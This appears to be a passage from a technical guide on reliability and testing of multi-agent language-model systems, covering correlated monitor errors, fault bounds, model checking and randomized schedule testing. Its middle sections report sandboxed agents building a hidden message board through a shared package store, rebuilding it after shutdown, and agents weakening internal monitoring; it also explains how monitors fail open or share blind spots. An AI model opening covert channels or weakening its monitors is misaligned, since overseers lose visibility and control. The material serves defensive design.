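Seven voters that depend on one provider can all crash together. A protocol that tolerates up to three crashes then produces no verdict until enough voters return. If no provider serves more than three of the seven, an outage at any one provider leaves at least the four voters the protocol needs.

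Monitors that run on language models have the same weakness. An outage is dangerous when it stops the monitor but not its agents. This can happen if the agents switch to a backup model when their usual one fails, as Abnormal's do, and the monitor has no backup. If the monitor and agents use the same provider and both stop, little harm follows. Shared retry software can also cut a monitor off. If agents cause so many errors that HiveMind temporarily rejects all requests, it also rejects requests from any monitor that connects through it.

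A gate that lets actions through when its monitor doesn't respond loses the safety property when the system is under strain. It seems sensible to give monitors a separate key and reserved capacity, and to have ordinary code renew the agents' leases only while the monitor is responding.

### Errors that models share

Suppose five monitors judge each action by majority vote, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If they miss independently, the chance that at least three miss the same action is

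10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 0.86%. If all five always miss the same actions, the vote misses 10%, and four of the monitors add nothing.

Partial overlap in the monitors' errors removes most of the benefit of voting. If all five monitors react identically in 30% of cases and err independently in the rest, the vote misses 0.7 × 0.86% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.6%. Nine monitors would lower this only to 3.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 3%. A vote can even do worse than a single monitor. If misses always come in groups of exactly three, spread evenly over the five monitors, the vote misses 16.7%, compared with 10% for each monitor.

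Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on exam questions and forecasts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of such questions, although the paper found no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models tended to share more errors. A designer who chooses only the best available models as monitors may therefore find that each works well alone but that combining their votes adds little.

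Majority votes can be less accurate when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote could have been less accurate than the best model just because the other models were weaker, so the 87% figure is clearer evidence of shared errors.

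*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at 568 forecasts each from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means perfectly matching ones. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from other work, and a surprising outcome makes most forecasters err in the same direction, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Taken at face value, the correlation means that three models are worth little more than one. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

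n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For three models with ρ = 0.77, this is 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring it above 1.3.

These figures don't carry over directly to monitors. A monitor usually answers "harmful" or "harmless", so two monitors that are both wrong about an action always give the same wrong answer. The operator therefore needs to know how often both are wrong about the same action. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure, which is the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would score about 5% on those actions, and two that always miss together would score 100%. An operator could estimate this score by replaying known incidents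 to each pair of monitors.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence for the same reason. In an evaluation at Abnormal, one review system marked 95 messages as confidently safe, and the company's reference agent agreed on 92 of them. Abnormal says this measures consistency, not accuracy. Both systems also use a shared catalogue of tools, so a faulty tool could mislead both.

#### What this means for fault bounds

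Under the 3t + 1 bound, seven voters can tolerate two Byzantine members, but the bound doesn't give the probability that three or more will fail. If each voter fails 10% of the time, that probability is 2.6% when failures are independent and 10% when all seven always fail together.

A voter with a wrong opinion isn't Byzantine unless it also breaks the protocol's rules. The protocol is at risk when several agents break those rules at once, for example because every copy of a model obeys hidden instructions in a web page.

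To survive such a failure in any one model, a group of seven can use the same model for at most two members, so it needs at least four different models. Even that may not be enough, since models from different companies can share errors. Using different kinds of monitors is probably safer, for example one language model, one fixed rule in ordinary code and one person. Giving them different evidence also helps, because three monitors that read the same faulty log will all be wrong.

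### A message board between isolated agents

People who run many tests in parallel usually treat each run as separate. OpenAI did so in July 2026, when it launched tens of thousands of agents on the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

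The sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents installed software packages. The store didn't isolate its users' activity, so agents could see what others had fetched and noticed each other before any of them sent a message. One agent then set up the main message board by creating folders in the store and writing messages as the folder names, which required only the permissions for installing packages. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages.

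One shared service connected all 1,200 agents, although none of the 719,400 possible pairs had a direct connection.

OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking for a file. Responders following up the 27 June alert found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and made it unavailable. OpenAI then stopped giving new workloads the login that agents had shared, restricted the requests they could make to the store, and resumed testing on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day, using folder names instead of files.

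Agents were still connected through their model's training after the first board closed. OpenAI had trained the model behind the new board while the first one existed. Its review of training records found that agents had in rare cases learned to use improvised channels, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. Separate sandboxes can't make agents independent if they all run on a model that has learned to look for other agents.

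The agents also had the same reason to look for help. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason could be more likely to take part, so a short trial might have missed the problem.

The exact numbers are less certain than the failure. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on error-prone AI agents for much of the analysis. Their data was also missing a small part of the communication, so the true totals may be higher.

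Several guarantees fail when agents can communicate through a channel that nobody has modelled. Test runs are no longer independent trials. Logs don't record one agent's influence on another, as with Lamport's telephone call. A limit on the number of faulty agents can also be wrong if it assumes that agents fail independently, because one agent can persuade hundreds of others. Rules that a resource enforces itself, such as a payment provider's refusal of a second refund, are more reliable, as long as the agents can't change the resource's software.

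OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such supporting services and adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. A useful check on any shared service is whether one agent's actions there can change what another agent observes, including cached files, error messages and response times. A separate copy of the package store for each run would pass this check if the copies share nothing else.

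Agents may also change the monitoring itself. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported two cases of this during internal coding tasks.

### Assumptions and the guarantees that depend on them

| Assumption | How it fails | Guarantee lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has a fair chance to act | Hard tasks lose races, and serving software ranks agents | Every agent eventually finishes | Safety properties proved for every schedule |
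| Timing doesn't depend on content | Objections take longer to write than approvals | The first replies represent the group | No two verdicts, if the protocol is safe under every schedule |
| Agents that share no data don't affect each other | They share rate limits, processors and retry rules | Speeds and time limits measured with fewer agents | Correctness of work in separate copies |
| At most t voters crash | One outage stops all users of a provider | A verdict in finite time | No two verdicts, with majority-based protocols |
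| At most t voters are Byzantine | One misleading text affects every copy of a model | Agreement itself | Limits that each resource enforces for itself |
| Monitors err independently | Models share blind spots, tools and evidence | The 0.86% miss rate of a five-member vote | A worst-case miss rate of 16.7% if each monitor misses 10% |
| Agents communicate only through known channels | A shared service carries messages | Isolation, separate trials and complete causal logs | Rules enforced by resources that agents can't alter |
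| Agents can't change their monitor | Agents with access to its code or settings weaken it | Detection of misbehaviour | Gates and leases that run outside the agents' reach |

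## Testing a group of agents under many schedules

Running a group of agents a thousand times usually tests far fewer than a thousand schedules, because similar prompts on similarly loaded machines keep producing similar orders of events. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) measured this in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, using an ordinary program whose threads (parts that run at the same time) share a work queue. Of 168 possible pairs of events from different threads, repeated runs under heavy load covered at most 20%, and runs after the 8,192nd covered no new pairs.

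Tests with agents can miss conflicts in the same way. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 30 recorded runs in which language-model agents moved around simulated worlds. The parts they could reconstruct contained 5,379 proposed actions, but two agents never made valid attempts to enter the same place at once. The runs therefore couldn't show how well the software handles such a conflict. A tester has to choose the schedules deliberately to find faults of this kind.

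### Checking every state of a small model

In *model checking*, a designer writes a short formal description of the protocol, including each agent's steps, the locks and the messages. Wherever an agent might choose between actions, the description lists every choice. A program then starts from the initial state, takes every possible next step, and checks the rules in each new state until it finds no new states. If a state breaks a rule, the program prints a *counterexample*, the list of steps that led there. For the stock count, one counterexample is "A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes".

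Many schedules lead to the same state, and the checker continues from each state only once. The number of states can still be large, because each state has to include shared data and messages in transit as well as each agent's position.

*Partial-order reduction* saves more work by skipping schedules that differ only in the order of independent actions. Two actions are independent if both orders lead to the same state and neither action can make the other possible or impossible. In the stock count, the two reads are independent, so their order doesn't matter when both agents read before either writes. The checker therefore needs to check only four of the six schedules.

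The saving grows as agents do more private work. Three agents with ten steps each have about 5.6 trillion schedules. If each agent touches shared state only twice, to read and then write the stock count, at most 90 orders matter.

It is hard to know which of the agents' actions are independent. If nobody can predict what a shell command will read or change, the checker has to assume it could conflict with any other action. If a tool's declaration leaves out a file that the tool reads, the checker may skip the one schedule that fails.

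In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) applied model checking to protocols written by a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each of 48 task descriptions into a protocol for three to seven agents. The model checker TLC then tested each protocol, and Claude used any counterexample to repair it. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The smallest finished protocol had 30 states and the largest had 7.7 million, and each check took less than a minute.

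Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In one common pattern, a coordinator exits after receiving the expected number of reports. If a worker's tool call fails and the worker reports again, nothing is left to receive the second report. All nine protocols that used only locks passed the first time, including one for seven dining philosophers, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook solution.

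A full search soon becomes impractical as the group grows. *S-Bus* reports a search of 20.8 million states for three agents, but only a reduced version for four. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a check of three agents that share one item. Its author believes the rules also hold for ten agents but declines to claim it.

### What a proof leaves open

The result for each protocol covers every schedule within the limits of the protocol's description, which by default allowed up to three waiting messages per channel. It rules out deadlock but not livelock or starvation. Xia and colleagues left those out because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting drafts, so requiring every run to finish would exclude correct protocols.

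Agents can also depart from a verified protocol. In the experiments, each agent received its part of the protocol as a prompt. Software rejected any lock or message that the protocol didn't include, but nothing enforced the order of an agent's steps. On 15 tasks, 14.1% of runs with verified protocols ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 31.1% of runs with unverified ones.

A larger comparison used GPT-5 mini on all 48 tasks, with 432 runs for each arrangement.

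| How the agents coordinated | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat without locks or a protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Protocol in the prompt only | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Protocol in the prompt, and software rejects other operations | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| A mediator handles every lock and message | 4.5% | 44.7% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so many runs stalled on their last few objectives.

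A description can also stop matching the task. When TLC ran out of time, some repairs simplified the retries until the check could finish, so the result was valid for a simpler protocol than the task required.

The running code may also differ from the description. *S-Bus* includes a machine-checked proof of its main rules for any number of agents, but only tests connect that proof to the actual program. *AgentRFC* (2026) narrows this gap by turning counterexamples into sequences of steps and replaying them against a live implementation. This can confirm that the software shares a fault with the description, but it can't rule out faults that exist only in the software.

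### Testing with random priorities

*Probabilistic concurrency testing*, which Burckhardt and colleagues introduced, runs the real program and needs no formal description. It relies on the observation that most faults need only a few events to happen in a particular order. The *depth* of a fault is the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantees it will occur. The missing sale in the stock count has depth 2, because A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes. A deadlock between two agents that take two locks in opposite orders also has depth 2.

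To look for faults of depth d among n agents that take at most k steps in total, the scheduler does the following in each run:

1. It gives the agents random priorities and reserves d − 1 lower priorities for later.
2. It picks d − 1 random step numbers between 1 and k as *change points*.
3. At each step, it lets only the highest-priority agent that isn't blocked act.
4. At a change point, it moves the agent that has just acted to one of the reserved priorities.

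Each run finds a given fault of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

The proof shows that a run is sure to find the fault if one particular agent starts with the lowest priority and each change point falls on a particular step of its own. The agent has probability 1/n of starting with the lowest priority, and each change point has probability 1/k of falling on its step. Since the scheduler makes these choices independently, the probabilities multiply.

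For the stock count, with two agents and four steps, the guaranteed minimum probability of triggering the failure is 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because the run fails whenever the change point is step 1. In that case, the first agent reads the count and drops in priority, the other agent reads and writes, and the first then writes its outdated result.

The table shows what the guarantee means for five agents that take 100 steps in total. The times assume that runs follow one another.

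| Depth | Chance per run, at least | Runs for a 95% chance | Time at 30 seconds per step | Time at 1 millisecond per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 | 12 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | 52 days | 2.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 | 14 years | 4.2 hours |

Running many copies of the test at once would save time but not money. Only steps that can affect other agents need to count towards k, so an agent's private reasoning doesn't increase the number of runs needed.

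Picking an agent at random at every step can be much worse at finding faults than giving the agents random priorities. Suppose a fault appears only if agent A finishes 20 steps before agent B takes its first. Random picks produce that order in about one run in a million, while random priorities produce it in half of all runs.

Burckhardt and colleagues ran each of six programs a million times. Ordinary stress testing never triggered the fault in three of them. Random priorities triggered all six faults, in 0.2% to 70% of runs, depending on the program. The 70% rate was for the compression program PBZIP2, where the guaranteed minimum was only about 0.01%. Measured rates can be much higher than the guarantee because it is a worst case and many faults can arise in several ways.

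According to *REINS* (2026), controlling the schedule has since become one of the main ways to find such faults in ordinary programs. The paper explores whether a language-model agent can help choose the schedules, but the programs it tests are still conventional threaded ones.

### When one schedule gives several behaviours

The guarantee treats a fault as a set of schedules under which every run fails. With language models, the schedule alone doesn't determine what happens. An agent may reread the stock count before writing in one run but not in the next, even if the order of actions up to that point was the same. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* reports a pilot test in which a workflow with three agents produced a concurrency fault in some sessions but not in others, because the model varied the order of its tool calls within a turn.

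*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the outputs of hosted models still vary at a sampling temperature of 0. The variation comes from rounding errors, which depend on the order of arithmetic operations. That order changes with the number of requests the server processes together.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks and reran each one three times at temperature 0 to measure how often failures recur. A rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so for 41% of the failures. Replaying recorded replies up to a chosen point and then continuing live raised these figures to 81% and 52%. A tester who wants to confirm a scheduling fault faces the same difficulty, although the failures in this study weren't specifically scheduling faults.

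A weaker form of the guarantee survives. Imagine that all the models' random choices are fixed before the run, independently of the schedule. Each set of choices then turns the agents into a deterministic program. If a fraction q of these programs contain a fault of depth d, each run finds one with probability at least

q / (n × k^(d−1))

With q = 10%, the five agents need about 15,000 runs instead of 1,500 to find a fault of depth 2. But nobody knows q in advance, so testers can't use the formula to decide when to stop. The formula may also fail if the schedule changes the load on the server and the load changes the model's output.

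### Recordings, stand-ins and fixed seeds

Testers can make runs repeatable by replacing the live model, but each replacement limits what the test can find.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can later run one part with new code and replay the rest from the recording. In one example, an agent asked to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the customer wanted to trade about $1,000. The test replays the agent's request and runs a new version of the trading tool to check whether the tool blocks the sale.

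Tests of this kind rejected the faulty code and accepted the repair in all six incidents that Chawla and Koul tried. Recording added 23 microseconds per call, and replaying a full recording needed no model calls. The incidents were small, though, and used simulated models.

Recorded replies are unsuitable for testing new schedules, because each reply depends on what the agent read when it was recorded. Suppose a tester records the stock agents running one after the other, so A's reply is "write 9" and B's is "write 8". The tester then replays these replies on a schedule where both agents read before either writes. B now reads 10 but still writes 8, as recorded, so the final count is correct and the test misses the fault. A recording of the faulty schedule causes the opposite error. Both replies are "write 9", so the test fails even when the agents take turns.

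Chronicle wouldn't detect either mistake, since it checks only how many times each call occurs. It also doesn't capture tool calls that run at the same time. Luan and colleagues' system compares each request with the recorded one and stops if they differ. This avoids false results, but the test ends as soon as the new schedule changes what an agent reads.

**Scripted stand-ins.** A short program that follows fixed rules can stand in for an agent. It runs quickly and works under any schedule because it can respond to whatever it reads. Chen and colleagues used such programs to test how a simulated world settles conflicting moves. They tried all 720 orders in which six agents' moves could arrive, in eight situations and under five policies, for a total of 28,800 trials. In a separate test, four users requested a resource with room for one, two or three. An old version of the software admitted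 too many in all 72 cases.

Their results also show why a test has to measure progress. One policy rejected every agent involved in a conflict, so the order of arrival never mattered. But when six agents had to pass through a doorway, only 31% reached their goals in time under this policy, compared with 90% when random tickets decided which agent went first.

Stand-ins can't show how a language model would react to a conflict, such as whether it would misjudge a notice that something had changed. Chen and colleagues say a balanced comparison with live models is still missing. One of their live trials stopped with a server error after six time steps, only one of which contained a conflict.

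*Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time and starts from the same random seed. If the tools and clocks are also repeatable, a tester can change the schedule, let the model respond to what it now reads, and rely on the original guarantee again. But the guarantee then covers only that model and seed, and the test leaves out the hosted model the company may actually use and the timing patterns of a busy service.

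The tester also has to decide what counts as the same result. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between matches in printed outputs, database changes, verdicts from a task checker, and the hidden state that later steps need. In its experiments, two ways of reconstructing runs differed greatly under strict text comparison, but the difference mostly disappeared when only the final database and the verdict had to match.

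It seems sensible to search for dangerous schedules using stand-ins for the models, then run live models repeatedly under them. A gate that already handles every tool call can impose the chosen order by delaying some calls.

### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose 1,000 test runs produce no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. In general, if N runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. With a failure rate of 0.3%, a system that makes 10,000 runs a day would still fail about 30 times a day.

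Calculating an upper limit on the failure rate this way requires independent trials. *S-Bus* reports no corrupted data in 200,880 attempts to save changes, and derives an upper limit of 0.0015% per attempt. But these attempts came from 1,350 runs, and attempts in the same run may not be independent because they share agents, a task and similar timing. Treating each run as one trial gives a limit of 0.22% per run.

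The limit also applies only to the mix of schedules tested. Suppose the tester always starts the two stock agents a minute apart and each finishes within 30 seconds, so they never overlap and all 1,000 runs succeed. If a single message later starts both agents at once, a sale may go missing nearly every time. An adversarial scheduler would choose an order that loses a sale in every run, so the failure rate could be 100%. Another 10,000 runs with the same starting times wouldn't reveal the problem.

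Clean runs with random priorities support a stronger conclusion, because the scheduler's choices have known probabilities. If five deterministic stand-ins take at most 100 steps in total, a given fault of depth 2 has at most a 5% chance of going undetected in 1,500 runs. This bound holds even if ordinary timing would never trigger the fault, but it applies only to the inputs and stand-ins in the test.
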